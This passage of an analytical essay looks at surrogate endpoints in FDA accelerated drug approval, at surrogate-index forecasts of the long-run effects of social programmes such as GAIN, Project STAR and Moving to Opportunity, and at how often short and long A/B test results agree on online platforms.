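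One cause of delay is that approval makes the trial harder to run, since patients can now get the drug without joining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial needs 600 patients and then a year of follow-up. While the drug is available only in the trial, 25 patients a month enrol, so enrolment takes two years and the results come after three. If enrolment falls to 10 a month once any doctor can prescribe the drug, enrolment takes five years and the results come after six.

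The company has little financial incentive to confirm the drug's benefit quickly. It earns the same price for a provisional drug as for a confirmed one, unless insurers object, and a negative result could end its sales. According to HCPLive, Deshmukh and colleagues say that manufacturers face few consequences for delay. Some delays have more innocent causes. BioPharma Dive's report on the inspector general's findings lists changes in the standard of care and in who owns the drug. If doctors adopt a better treatment midway through a trial, the control group is receiving outdated care, and the company may have to redesign the trial.

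The best evidence that the timing of confirmatory trials matters comes from the 102 cancer indications in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, all of which FDA eventually converted to regular approval. Conversion took a median of 2.78 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, compared with 5.59 years for the 21 indications whose trial had not started.

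Starting trials earlier probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Time is measured from approval, so a trial that began before approval automatically has a head start. Companies may also start trials sooner for drugs they believe in. The researchers left out 34 indications that were still awaiting a decision, which presumably include some of the slowest.

The researchers also found that conversion took a median of 2.15 years when the trial showed longer survival and 3.70 years when it did not. This could be because companies hurry when they expect good news, or because a larger effect takes fewer deaths to detect. Either way, the researchers advise patients and doctors to treat a long delay as a warning sign. Auditors can use this sign too, because a delay is visible long before any result.

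### What waiting costs

Waiting for a drug's final trial to finish harms patients who could have benefited from it sooner. Merck says that accelerated approval made pembrolizumab available about three years earlier than the traditional route would have. The most cited estimate of the total effect, in life-years, is the one by Benedict and colleagues mentioned earlier.

To produce a figure like that, a modeller has to estimate when each drug would have arrived without early approval, how many people took it in the meantime, and how much longer they lived than they would have on another treatment. Only the number of users can be counted, and usually not exactly. If a drug would have arrived two years later rather than three, its early-access gain shrinks by about a third. Trial patients also tend to be fitter than those in ordinary practice, so trial gains may not carry over. The hardest choice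 is how to count drugs with no survival result. Counting them as zero may understate the benefit, while projecting their benefit from the marker assumes the link that the confirmatory trial is supposed to test. The published range is wide but entirely positive.

Waiting also affects which drugs companies develop. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found that companies put more cancer research into late-stage disease, where patients die soon and trials finish quickly, than into early-stage disease or prevention. One reason they give is that companies usually file patents before trials begin, so a long trial uses up years of protected sales. The other is that companies may care less about distant profits than society cares about distant benefits. The pattern was different in blood cancers, where regulators have long accepted surrogate endpoints,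 and Budish and colleagues take this as evidence that trial length causes the skew toward late-stage disease.

If they are right, surrogate endpoints would do the most good in early disease and prevention, where a survival trial might take fifteen years. But surrogates save little time in trials of the very sick, so approving late-stage drugs sooner does little to correct the imbalance. Longer follow-up also gives unexpected harms more time to appear, so the longest trials may be the riskiest to skip.

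### An invented example of the break-even point

Suppose 10,000 people a year develop a disease. A new drug improves a marker. If the drug works, each patient gains 0.5 years of life. If it doesn't, each loses 0.2 years, through side effects or because they gave up a better treatment. A confirmatory trial takes three years. The FDA can approve the drug now and withdraw it if the trial fails, or wait for the result.

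Write $p$ for the chance that the drug works. Approving now pays if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

$$0.5\,p > 0.2\,(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{0.2}{0.5+0.2} \approx 0.29$$

The number of patients and the length of the trial cancel out because the same 30,000 people face both the possible gain and the possible loss. So a drug that is more likely to fail than to work can still be worth approving.

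Now suppose that approval slows the trial, as in the enrolment example, and the answer takes six years. The gain doesn't grow. If the drug works, patients would have had it from the fourth year anyway, so early approval still adds only three years of access. If the drug doesn't work, patients take it for six years instead of three:

$$3 \times 0.5\,p > 6 \times 0.2\,(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{1.2}{1.5+1.2} \approx 0.44$$

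If the drug stays on sale for twelve years, as Makena did, the threshold is 0.62.

A compromise is to withhold approval until the trial is fully enrolled. In the enrolment example, that takes two years, and the result follows a year later. Patients gain only one year of early access, but if the drug fails, they take it for only one year. The table shows the expected life-years gained or lost compared with waiting for the result.

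| Chance that the drug works | Approve now, result in 3 years | Approve now, result in 6 years | Approve after 2 years, result in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1,800 | −6,600 | −600 |
| 0.35 | +1,350 | −2,550 | +450 |
| 0.50 | +4,500 | +1,500 | +1,500 |
| 0.70 | +8,700 | +6,900 | +2,900 |

If approval would slow the trial to six years, it is better for FDA to wait until enrolment is complete before approving any drug with less than an even chance of working. For drugs with a better chance, two more years of access outweigh the harm of a delayed trial result. The best option by far is for the company to fully enrol the trial before it applies, so that FDA can approve the drug at once without slowing the trial.

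Liu and colleagues found a proven benefit for 43% of the older cancer indications, or 51% of those with a result. If either share were a new drug's chance of success, approving it would, on average, clearly do more good than harm with a three-year trial and about as much good as harm with a six-year one. This comparison is rough because the count has the limits already described and the loss of 0.2 years is invented.

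That loss matters as much as the delay. If patients have no other treatment and the side effects are mild, the loss might be only 0.05 years, and the threshold falls to about 0.09 with a three-year trial and 0.17 with a six-year one. If patients would live for years on existing treatment and the drug sometimes kills them, the loss could equal the gain, and the thresholds rise to 0.50 and 0.67. The example also leaves out the price of the drug and what doctors learn from the trial about similar drugs.

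### The case for speed and the case for waiting

People with a fatal disease and no treatment left mostly argue for speed. A result that arrives in three years doesn't help someone who expects to live for one, and they think the risk should be theirs to take. In the example's terms, they have little to lose, so even a small chance that the drug works justifies approval. Most of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed, who came from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and elsewhere, accepted that some drugs approved this way will turn out not to work. They saw these failures as a consequence of early access, not as evidence that anyone had made a mistake.

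Drug companies add that earlier revenue makes some drugs worth developing, particularly for rare diseases. Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, raised concerns about "time-intensive requirements" in the accelerated approval pathway in a February 2026 report, according to McDermott+ (2026). He recommended writing into law FDA's recent measures for treatments for small populations. If a disease has only a few hundred patients, a confirmatory trial that has to be under way before approval may need to enroll most of them.

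Those who would rather wait say that patients cannot choose freely without the necessary information. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch argues, in *What Happens if Post Approval Studies Are Delayed*, that leaving the decision to patients "shirks an important obligation for FDA". In her view, the agency must make sure that drugs are shown to be safe and effective, and hold companies to producing the evidence. Insurers also object to paying high prices for drugs that may not work. They respond by restricting access, which patients and manufacturers describe as an unfair second barrier.

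Some critics of approvals based on weak evidence want FDA to use accelerated approval more. The analysis of cancer approvals that RAPS reported found that the share based on response rate rose from 10% in 2006–2010 to 43% in 2021–2025, while the share based on survival fell from 40% to 19%. The researchers object that many of these approvals were regular rather than accelerated from the start. Provisional approval is still better than permanent approval without a confirmatory trial, even if the trial is late.

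I don't expect either side to persuade the other about patients' rights, but much of the practical dispute depends on how much harm a failed drug does and how long it stays on sale. The harm varies with the disease and the drug. The people who write the conditions of approval have a good deal of control over how long the drug stays on sale.

### Designing a provisional permission

Having the confirmatory trial under way at approval protects enrolment and shows that the company has found hospitals willing to take part. Where possible, the trial should be mostly enrolled by then, since patients can get the drug by prescription instead of joining a trial that has just opened. Even in a fully enrolled trial, control patients can switch to the drug once it is on sale.

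A deadline for follow-up results does little if the regulator can extend it without consequences. The National Center for Health Research, an advocacy group, cites Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. FDA approved it in 2016 and required results by 2020. The company started the study in 2020, and FDA extended the deadline to 2024. In the meantime, FDA gave accelerated approval to three more of the company's drugs, none of which had a completed follow-up study when the group wrote. If approval lapsed on a set date unless renewed, the company would lose sales by being late. But a useful drug could then leave the market because its trial was slow for reasons nobody could control.

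The conditions of a provisional approval should state which outcome the confirmatory trial will measure, in which patients, at what dose and against what comparison. FDA's cancer guidance describes one way to do this, in which a single randomised trial supports provisional approval based on an early marker and then continues until it can support regular approval. The later result applies to the drug, dose and patients that FDA approved.

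Naming the outcome in advance also prevents a company from choosing a favourable one later. The FDA refused to approve the lung cancer drug ivonescimab after it fell short on its planned survival test and its maker, Summit Therapeutics, relied on survival analyses devised afterwards. The agency treated those analyses as exploratory, according to BioSpace's *Ivonescimab’s changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design*. Companies can still change the named outcome while a trial is running. In a later trial of ivonescimab, Summit changed progression-free survival from a secondary outcome to a main one, alongside survival. Merck instead made survival the only main outcome in two of its lung cancer trials. An auditor should therefore compare the outcome named at approval with the one reported, and ask who agreed to any change.

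Provisional approval needs a party with the legal power to withdraw it and the willingness to use that power. FDA now has the power in a more usable form, but using it is harder for officials who are reversing their own decision. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reviewed 24 approvals and found problems with three, all of which FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. Two of those drugs have since left the market, and the confirmatory trial for the third is late. The inspector general recommended that FDA define when its accelerated approval council must advise on an application. The 2022 law has a similar safeguard at the withdrawal stage, where a company can appeal to an official who took no part in the proposed withdrawal and doesn't report to anyone who did, apart from the commissioner.

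Outside medicine, whoever approves something provisionally has to write the conditions for confirming it into a contract or a budget. A school district that likes the first year's results of a reading scheme could buy it for half its schools, chosen at random, and promise it to the rest in three years if it works. The contract would name the test in advance, such as a reading and mathematics exam at age 11 that teachers have not seen, and would expire unless the school board voted to renew it after seeing the scores. The schools still waiting are the comparison group, so the district must not give them the scheme early.

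## Forecasting the long-run effects of social programmes

The school district in that example would learn after three years whether its pupils read better, but not whether they would earn more at thirty. Few evaluations follow people for that long. Chen and Ritzwoller (2022), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, mention a review of experiments in early childhood education that found only one with results on adult employment. Evaluators therefore often publish a list of early results and leave officials to guess the long-run effects.

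Researchers can replace the guess with a surrogate index, a forecast of the final outcome that combines several early results, weighted by how well they have predicted that outcome for other people. The index needs only one new experiment, whereas estimating a trial-level association takes many finished trials, and social policy rarely has many trials of the same programme. However, it relies on the correlation between early results and the final outcome across people, which in medicine has often been a poor guide to the effect of a treatment.

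### How the index works

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the method for two sets of data. One is a new experiment, which records each person's group and early results but ends too soon to record the final outcome. The other is a set of older records on different people, with both their early results and their final outcome. The older records don't have to show who took part in any programme. The analyst then takes three steps:

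1. Use the older records to estimate the average final outcome for people with each pattern of early results.
2. Give everyone in the experiment, in both groups, the estimate that matches their own early results.
3. Subtract the control group's average estimate from the treated group's.

With $S$ for the early results and $Y$ for the final outcome, this is

$$h(s) = E[Y \mid S=s,\ \text{older records}]$$

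$$\text{forecast effect} = E[h(S) \mid \text{treated}] - E[h(S) \mid \text{control}]$$

The function $h$ is the surrogate index. Its inputs can also include facts known before the programme began, such as age and past earnings. If $h$ is a linear regression, the forecast is the sum of the programme's effects on the markers, each multiplied by that marker's weight in the regression. This is the $a \times b$ of the section on causal links, with several markers instead of one and with $c$, the effect that bypasses them, assumed to be zero.

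A hypothetical job training programme randomly assigns people to training or to a control group and follows them for 18 months. Older records from the same region show how often people with similar early histories were employed over the following decade.

| Quarters employed, out of the first six | Long-run employment in the older records | Share of control group | Share of treated group |
|---|---|---|---|
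| 0–1 | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 2–4 | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| 5–6 | 75% | 20% | 30% |
| Forecast of long-run employment | | 38.5% | 44.0% |

The control group's forecast is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 45 + 0.2 × 75 = 38.5, and the treated group's is 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 45 + 0.3 × 75 = 44.0, so the forecast effect is 5.5 percentage points. The early effect was larger, at about 8 points over the first six quarters, if people in the three rows worked 0.5, 3 and 5.5 quarters on average. The forecast effect is smaller because some people who work steadily at first are out of work later, and some who start badly recover.

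### What has to be true

The first assumption is that people were assigned to the programme at random, or at least that the analyst has adjusted for everything that affected who got it. Suppose the training centre had taken volunteers who would have split 40/30/30 even without training. The forecast would still be 5.5 points, all of it due to the kind of people who volunteer. Selection can also lower the forecast, for example if caseworkers send the people who are hardest to place in jobs.

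*Surrogacy* is Prentice's fourth condition applied to all the markers together. It requires that people with the same early results have the same prospects with or without the programme. Athey and colleagues argue that this condition is easier to meet with several markers than with one. For example, schooling may raise wages through mathematics, language and social skills, and a mathematics test would capture only one of these. Using several tests also makes it harder for a school to look good by coaching pupils for one of them.

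Suppose the training in the example also gives people a lasting skill that doesn't affect their early employment but makes every trained person 3 points more likely to be employed in the long run. The true effect is then 8.5 points, and the forecast of 5.5 misses more than a third of it. If trainees had instead rushed into poor jobs that later reduced their long-run employment by 6 points, the true effect would be −0.5 points, but the forecast would still be a gain of 5.5. The forecast can therefore be too low or too high, depending on whether the effects it misses are good or bad.

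Surrogacy can fail even when the markers capture every route from the programme to the outcome. The World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, by David McKenzie, gives an example based on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Some women work with or without a subsidy, some work only while they have one, and some never work. With invented shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, older records would show that the women who work at 23 are the same ones who work at 30. A subsidy that raises employment at 23 from 30% to 60% would then lead to a forecast gain of 30 points at age 30, when the real gain would be zero. The forecast would be wrong because the workers in the older records worked without a subsidy, while the women the subsidy brought into work would stop when it ended. McKenzie would trust an index more if it covered a period after the subsidy ended and included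 wages, hours, mental health and attitudes to future work.

*Comparability* is the assumption that early results predict the final outcome in the same way in the older records and in the new experiment. Suppose jobs are less secure where the new programme runs. Long-run employment there is 65% instead of 75% among people employed for 5–6 quarters, and 25% instead of 20% among those employed for 0–1 quarters. The true effect is then 4.0 points, so the forecast is 1.5 points too high. If early employment predicted later employment more strongly in the new place, the forecast would be too low.

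A difference that is the same for everyone does no harm. If long-run employment in the new place were 10 points lower in all three rows, both groups' forecasts would be 10 points too high, and the error would vanish in the subtraction. Athey and colleagues derive general formulas for the errors from surrogacy and comparability. If the older records come from people who never took the programme, a simpler version is

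$$\text{true effect} - \text{forecast} = \sum_s d(s)\,P_1(s) + \sum_s \big[m(s) - h(s)\big]\,\big[P_1(s) - P_0(s)\big]$$

Here $P_1(s)$ and $P_0(s)$ are the shares of the treated and control groups with early results $s$, $m(s)$ is the long-run outcome of untreated people with those results in the new place, and $d(s)$ is how much higher the outcome is for treated people with the same results. The first sum is the error from a failure of surrogacy, and equals 3 in the skill example. The second is the error from a failure of comparability, and equals 5 × (−0.1) + (−10) × 0.1 = −1.5 in the example of insecure jobs. The second error is small if the programme barely changed the early results, because $P_1$ and $P_0$ are then nearly the same.

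Nobody can check surrogacy or comparability from the two data sets alone, because no person in them has both a known treatment and a known final outcome. As later results come in, an analyst can make a partial check by forecasting second-year results from first-year results and comparing the forecast with what happened. A good match makes the ten-year forecast more credible, though the programme could still have effects that appear only later.

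### How close the forecasts have come

The best way to test the method is to take an old experiment whose final outcome is known, hide that outcome, and forecast it. Athey and colleagues did this with Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work in the late 1980s. They used the trial in Riverside, where 4,405 people were eligible for the programme's services and 1,040 were not. Staff in Riverside urged people to take any job they could find. The older records came from 13,725 people in the Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego trials, and the researchers ignored who had been in the programme.

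Over nine years (36 quarters), the Riverside programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares this effect with the forecasts an analyst would have made from shorter periods, either by assuming that the early effect would last or by using a surrogate index built from employment, earnings and welfare receipt.

| Quarters of data used | Effect if the early gain simply lasted | Surrogate index |
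|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| Nine-year result | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The early gain was large but shrank as the control group found work, so projecting it forward would have given almost twice the true effect. With six quarters of data, the index was only 0.3 points off. It was also close on earnings, with a forecast gain of $239 a quarter against a measured $249.

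The forecast was also more precise than the nine-year measurement, with a standard error of 0.6 points compared with 1.2. These figures imply a gain of about half, although Athey and colleagues give it as 35% in their abstract. The forecast can be more precise because a person's employment over nine years also depends on events unrelated to the programme, such as illness, family moves and factory closures. Replacing the real record with a predicted one removes that noise. However, the smaller standard error accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that surrogacy or comparability is false.

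The test was also easier than it sounds, because the final outcome was the average over all 36 quarters, including the six used in the index. The effect was so large in those six quarters that they account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. The index still forecast the other 30 quarters well, implying an effect of about 5.0 points when the true figure was about 5.3.

The long follow-up also let the researchers test the assumptions directly. With only one quarter of early data, treated people in Riverside had long-run employment 5.2 points higher than control people with the same early record, so surrogacy clearly failed. With six quarters the gap was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability did worse, because even with six quarters of data, long-run employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than in the other places among people with the same early record and background, a gap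 unlikely to be due to chance. The forecast was probably still accurate because much of this difference was the same for treated and control people and cancelled out.

Without these assumptions, the data reveal very little about the long-run effect. Athey and colleagues calculated that if surrogacy might fail by any amount, the first six quarters are consistent with a true effect anywhere from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. If comparability might fail instead, the range is from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4. An analyst with six quarters of data in 1990 would not have known that this was enough, and a forecast from only three quarters would have been a third too small. Athey and colleagues propose a public library that records which early measures have matched long-run results for each kind of programme. This would help future analysts of job training, though GAIN provides evidence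 from only one programme in one state.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a broader test on nine randomised trials in developing countries, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. The programmes included cash grants to small businesses in Sri Lanka and Uganda, payments to families in Colombia and Mexico for keeping children in school, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy for depression in Pakistan. In each trial, they used the control group's data in place of older records and forecast the long-run outcome for both groups. People in the same trial should be comparable, so most of the error must come from the surrogacy assumption or the prediction.

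The index's forecasts were too low on average. To compare different outcomes, Bernard and colleagues divided every effect by the standard deviation of the outcome in the control group. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the forecasts were too low by 0.049 to 0.069, depending on the prediction method. The forecasts' standard errors were on average 52% of the trials' standard errors.

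Bernard and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. The more convincing one is that the trials didn't measure every route by which the programmes helped. If deworming raises income through both schooling and social skills, an index that includes only schooling will miss part of the gain. The other reason is that the predictions for individuals were bunched too closely around the average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any forecast made from partial information varies less than the outcomes it predicts, even if it is exactly right on average for people with the same early record.

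Bernard and colleagues found that how accurately an index predicted outcomes in the older records made no detectable difference to the error in the forecast effect, although the correlation between predicted and real outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92. This makes sense because many predictors of income, such as parents' wealth, are things the programme doesn't change. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that the index works. They also expected forecasts to get worse as the gap between the markers and the outcome grew, but their evidence on this was inconclusive. Programmes with one simple component seemed to have smaller errors than complex ones, but with only 16 programmes the difference could be chance.

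Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, but this is risky for a single programme. For their preferred method, the average error was −0.050, with a standard deviation of 0.089. If the errors are normally distributed, the forecast is too high in more than a quarter of cases. In eight of the nine trials, the forecasts also tended to be closer to zero than the measured effects, so the forecast for a harmful programme may understate the harm.

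The nine trials may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Researchers tend to go back after many years to programmes that worked early on, and the long-run effects of these programmes are the easiest to forecast. On the other hand, nobody designed the trials with an index in mind, and a team that planned to use one could measure more of the steps between the programme and the outcome. In Colombia, where the outcome was enrolling in university, the useful markers were staying in secondary school and taking the final exam. Elsewhere, an earlier measurement of the final outcome was often useful, such as income after four years as a marker of income after nine.

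### Relaxing the assumptions

Unmeasured ability can make people do well both early and late. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) presents a method that allows for this. Hung and Chen tested it on a trial of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the participants at random into two samples, and hid the final outcome in one and the treatment in the other. The markers were earnings and employment in the second and third years, and the final outcomes were earnings and employment in the fourth.

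In the trial, Job Corps raised weekly earnings in the fourth year by $15.30, but the ordinary surrogate index estimated a gain of only $7.05. Job Corps trainees, like others in training, earn less while they attend. In most records, people with low early earnings often have less ability and also earn less later. The index therefore counts the trainees' low early earnings as a sign of low later earnings, even though these are partly an investment in training.

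Hung and Chen correct for this with two extra measures that reflect the hidden ability in different ways. The first must be available in both samples. It may be related to the final outcome but must have no direct link to the treatment or the markers. The second is needed only in the older records. It may be related to the markers but must have no direct link to the final outcome. The relationship between the two measures shows how much of the link between early and late earnings is due to ability. For Job Corps, they used whether people held a high school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language.

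The corrected forecast was $16.43, close to the true figure, but its standard error was $7.92, more than twice that of the ordinary index. The 95% confidence interval runs from about $1 to $32, so the match may be partly luck. The conditions are also hard to satisfy. For example, a certificate may help someone get a job in the second year, which would be a direct link to a marker. The method still assumes that the programme affects the outcome only through the markers, so it would not capture the hidden skill in the invented example.

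Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, deal with markers that are imperfect readings of something nobody can observe. For example, attendance, punctuality and a supervisor's rating may each be a rough measure of how attached someone is to work. If the programme acts on attachment, no single reading satisfies surrogacy. Suppose an analyst has $k$ such readings, each equal to the true quantity plus independent error. The forecast is then, on average, the true effect multiplied by

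$$\frac{k\,\sigma_S^2}{k\,\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the true quantity and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, one reading recovers half the effect, three recover 75% and nine recover 90%. This could explain some of the shortfall in the nine trials, although it takes readings of the right quantities. Ten more measures of attachment do nothing for a programme that also works by improving people's health.

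With many markers, an ordinary regression can give too much weight to one that happened to correlate with the outcome in the older records. Lal and colleagues use ridge regression, which pulls all the weights towards zero. This makes the forecast more stable but somewhat too small. They tested it on GAIN by forecasting employment in the final year, a harder target than the nine-year average. The forecast became more accurate as they added more quarters and more kinds of measure, while an ordinary regression did not improve with more kinds of measure. The method is mainly intended for online companies, which record very many early measures.

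If the older records show who took the programme, the analyst doesn't need surrogacy. Chen and Ritzwoller describe this case, which Athey, Chetty and Imbens had proposed earlier. Suppose an experiment has measured the effect of free university tuition on enrolment, but graduation is still years away. If records of earlier students show who had free tuition, the analyst can compare the graduation rates of students with and without it, so a direct effect of the grant on graduation is no longer a problem. The two groups may still have differed to begin with. The method assumes that any such difference also shows up in the early results, and uses the experiment to correct for it. It can't be used for a new kind of programme, because no one in the older records has taken it.

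### What long follow-ups have found

None of these methods can forecast a change that does not yet show in the markers when the analyst measures them. Three large American experiments show how much the answer can depend on the date of measurement.

Project STAR in Tennessee randomly assigned 11,571 pupils and their teachers to small or regular classes between kindergarten and third grade. Pupils in small classes scored about 5 percentile points higher on tests. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues later matched the pupils to tax records in *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (2011). Pupils from small classes were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be at college at age 20, when the average attendance rate was 26.4%. The study detected no effect of class size on earnings at age 27, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

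The fading is clearest for class quality, which the researchers measured by how well a pupil's classmates did at the end of the year. A kindergarten class that was better by one standard deviation raised a pupil's scores by about 6 percentile points that year. By eighth grade the gain in scores had almost disappeared, but at age 27 these pupils earned about 3% more. A forecast based only on eighth-grade scores would have shown almost no effect, and one based only on kindergarten scores would have been more accurate. Teachers' ratings of effort and behaviour stayed higher throughout, so an index that included them could have picked up some of the gain in eighth grade. Athey and colleagues use class size as an example of how surrogacy can fail, because it may affect earnings through skills that tests don't capture.

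*Early gains followed by harm.* Tennessee also funds pre-kindergarten for four-year-olds from low-income families. Where too many families applied, a lottery decided which of 2,990 children were offered a place. Lipsey, Farran and Durkin (2018), in *Effects of the Tennessee Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior through Third Grade*, tested 1,076 of the children directly. Those who had attended were ahead by about 0.32 standard deviations at the end of the year, but the other children caught up during kindergarten.

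Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022) followed the full group to sixth grade. The children who had won a place had lower scores on state tests from third grade onwards, and the gap was largest in sixth grade. They also had more disciplinary offences and were more likely to be in special education. Nobody has established why. A forecast from the first year's tests would have had the wrong sign, so it could not have served as a lower bound. But sixth-grade scores are also only markers, and Project STAR is a reason not to treat them as conclusive evidence of how these children will do as adults.

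A programme's effects can be absent early and appear later. In the 1990s the Moving to Opportunity experiment offered housing vouchers by lottery to families in public housing in five cities. One group could use the voucher only in a low-poverty neighbourhood. Sanbonmatsu, Kling and colleagues tested more than 5,000 of the children four to seven years later and found no significant effect on test scores at any age (*Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, 2006). An index built on those scores would have given a forecast of about zero for the long-run effect.

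Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, then used tax records to follow the same children into adulthood. Those who were under 13 when their families used the restricted voucher to move earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children in the control group, or roughly $3,500 more a year. Those who moved as teenagers did no better than the control group, and possibly did slightly worse.

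In the Moving to Opportunity experiment, the teenagers, whom the move didn't help, were the first to reach adulthood. Even an evaluator who ignored test scores and waited for earnings would at first have seen results only for them. When the first final outcomes arrive, an auditor should check which participants they come from and whether the programme was likely to work differently for the rest. Matching participants to tax records made it possible to correct the early findings in both this experiment and Project STAR. A new programme can allow for such matching by recording participants' identities and getting their consent at the start, which costs little compared with tracing them twenty years later.

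## Comparing short and long experiments on online platforms

Online platforms can easily follow people over time, because users keep logging in and the company records what they do. A platform can also show a change to a random group of users while everyone else keeps the old version. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 of these experiments a year. The paper grew out of a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, and combines published studies with the experts' knowledge from their own companies.

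Most of these tests last two weeks or less, but the companies want to know about the next quarter or year. A typical problem is to predict from a week of clicks, comments and return visits whether a new way of ranking posts will raise the number of daily users in six months. At least seven platforms have run some tests of a single change for three months or more. Platforms such as Facebook also keep a *holdout group* of users who get none of the new changes. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that this lets them measure the combined effect of many changes over a longer period. A researcher can use a long test to check whether the decision a team would have made after two weeks was right.

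### How often short and long results agree

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared short and long experiments at Netflix. The 200 tests compared 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. For each version, the paper compared the average effect measured over 63 days with a forecast of it from the first 14 days. The forecast used a surrogate index built only from each user's early daily values of the same outcome. The two methods agreed about 95% of the time on whether a version was better, worse or not significantly different.

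That figure makes the forecast look better than it is. About 79% of the versions had no significant effect at 63 days, so someone who always answered "no difference" would have been right 79% of the time. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The forecast found no significant effect for 86.5% of versions, 7.5 points more than the 63-day results, so the two can agree on at most 92.5% of versions.

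Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the forecast, 79% also had a significant gain at 63 days. The forecast picked out 65% of all the versions with a significant gain at 63 days, and none of the versions it picked out was significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the successful versions is acceptable, because a company could compensate by running about 50% more tests, and a two-week cycle allows up to four times as many. This assumes that the extra ideas would be as good as the existing ones and that their gains add up.

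Some agreement was guaranteed because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. Two months may also be too short to capture long-run effects, as the advertising results below show.

Users may try a new feature only because it is new, or do badly with a new layout until they get used to it. Kohavi (2012) and his co-authors looked for experiments at Microsoft in which either effect turned a significant result in one direction into a significant result in the other, and found none. Most apparent trends in the first few days were noise. If a change has no effect, the first day's result still has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for the end of a three-week test. The estimate then drifts back towards zero as data accumulate, and if it started out negative, a hopeful team can mistake this for users getting used to the change.

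Kohavi therefore advises teams to stop any test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. But if Microsoft's teams were already doing this, few changes that started badly ran long enough to recover, so the search was unlikely to find one that did. The workshop participants also thought that reversals were rare and that published work exaggerates how common they are because they make interesting papers, though they admitted that systematic public evidence is scarce. The evidence is fairly good that changes that look helpful after two weeks seldom turn out to be harmful, but much weaker that changes that look harmful at first seldom turn out to be helpful.

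### Where the results changed

The best-known reversals involve the quality of what a platform shows. Facebook's ranking includes quality terms that push down clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry ads, and the company removed many of these terms for a random group of users. YouTube did the opposite, lowering the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, describes both cases. Sigerson and colleagues also describe a Facebook test that sent users only the notifications likely to be relevant to them, and a Pinterest test of badges, the marks on an app that signal something new.

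| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes quality terms | About 0.4% more posts and other items seen after 1 month | Lower overall activity after 2 years |
| YouTube demotes low-quality videos | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time above the holdout group after 3 months |
| Facebook filters notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after 1 year |
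| Pinterest adds badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| Pandora plays 1% more ads | Listening down about 0.02% in the first month | Listening down about 0.07% after 21 months |

The first three rows are reversals, and a two-week test would have led to the wrong decision in each. Facebook would have dropped the quality terms, YouTube would have kept the trashy videos, and the filtered notifications would have looked like a failure. But the evidence for these cases is weaker than for Netflix. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year Facebook result from a 2023 book by Horwitz and the YouTube result from a 2017 book by Doerr. They don't give the size of the later changes or confidence intervals for the early ones.

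In all three cases the early measure counted what people did on a visit, while the change affected whether they would want to come back. Clickbait gets clicks because it promises more than it delivers, and people take a while to learn that a service wastes their time. The clearest example is a test in which Microsoft deliberately worsened the results of its search engine, Bing. According to Sigerson and colleagues, users worked harder at first, rewriting their queries to finish the same task, and then gradually came back less often. Kohavi adds that bad results also make people click on more ads, because the ads look better by comparison. The worse search engine would have looked better on both queries and advertising revenue, so Microsoft's main measure for Bing was sessions per user.

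Google found something similar with ads. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports that people learn to ignore ads after seeing or clicking on poor ones. In a blog post of the same name, glinden (2022) says that showing fewer ads earned Google less money at first but more later, and that the company cut mobile advertising by half as a result. The workshop participants saw the same pattern in games that push players hard to spend money, which raises revenue until the players leave.

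The results of pricing tests can reverse for a different reason. Travellers can book a night at any time up to the stay, so a short test of a new pricing rule captures only some of the bookings. For example, a rule that raises prices far in advance and lowers them at the last minute would lose early bookings first and win some back later. Airbnb has found that this timing can reverse the sign of a result.

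### Advertising on Pandora

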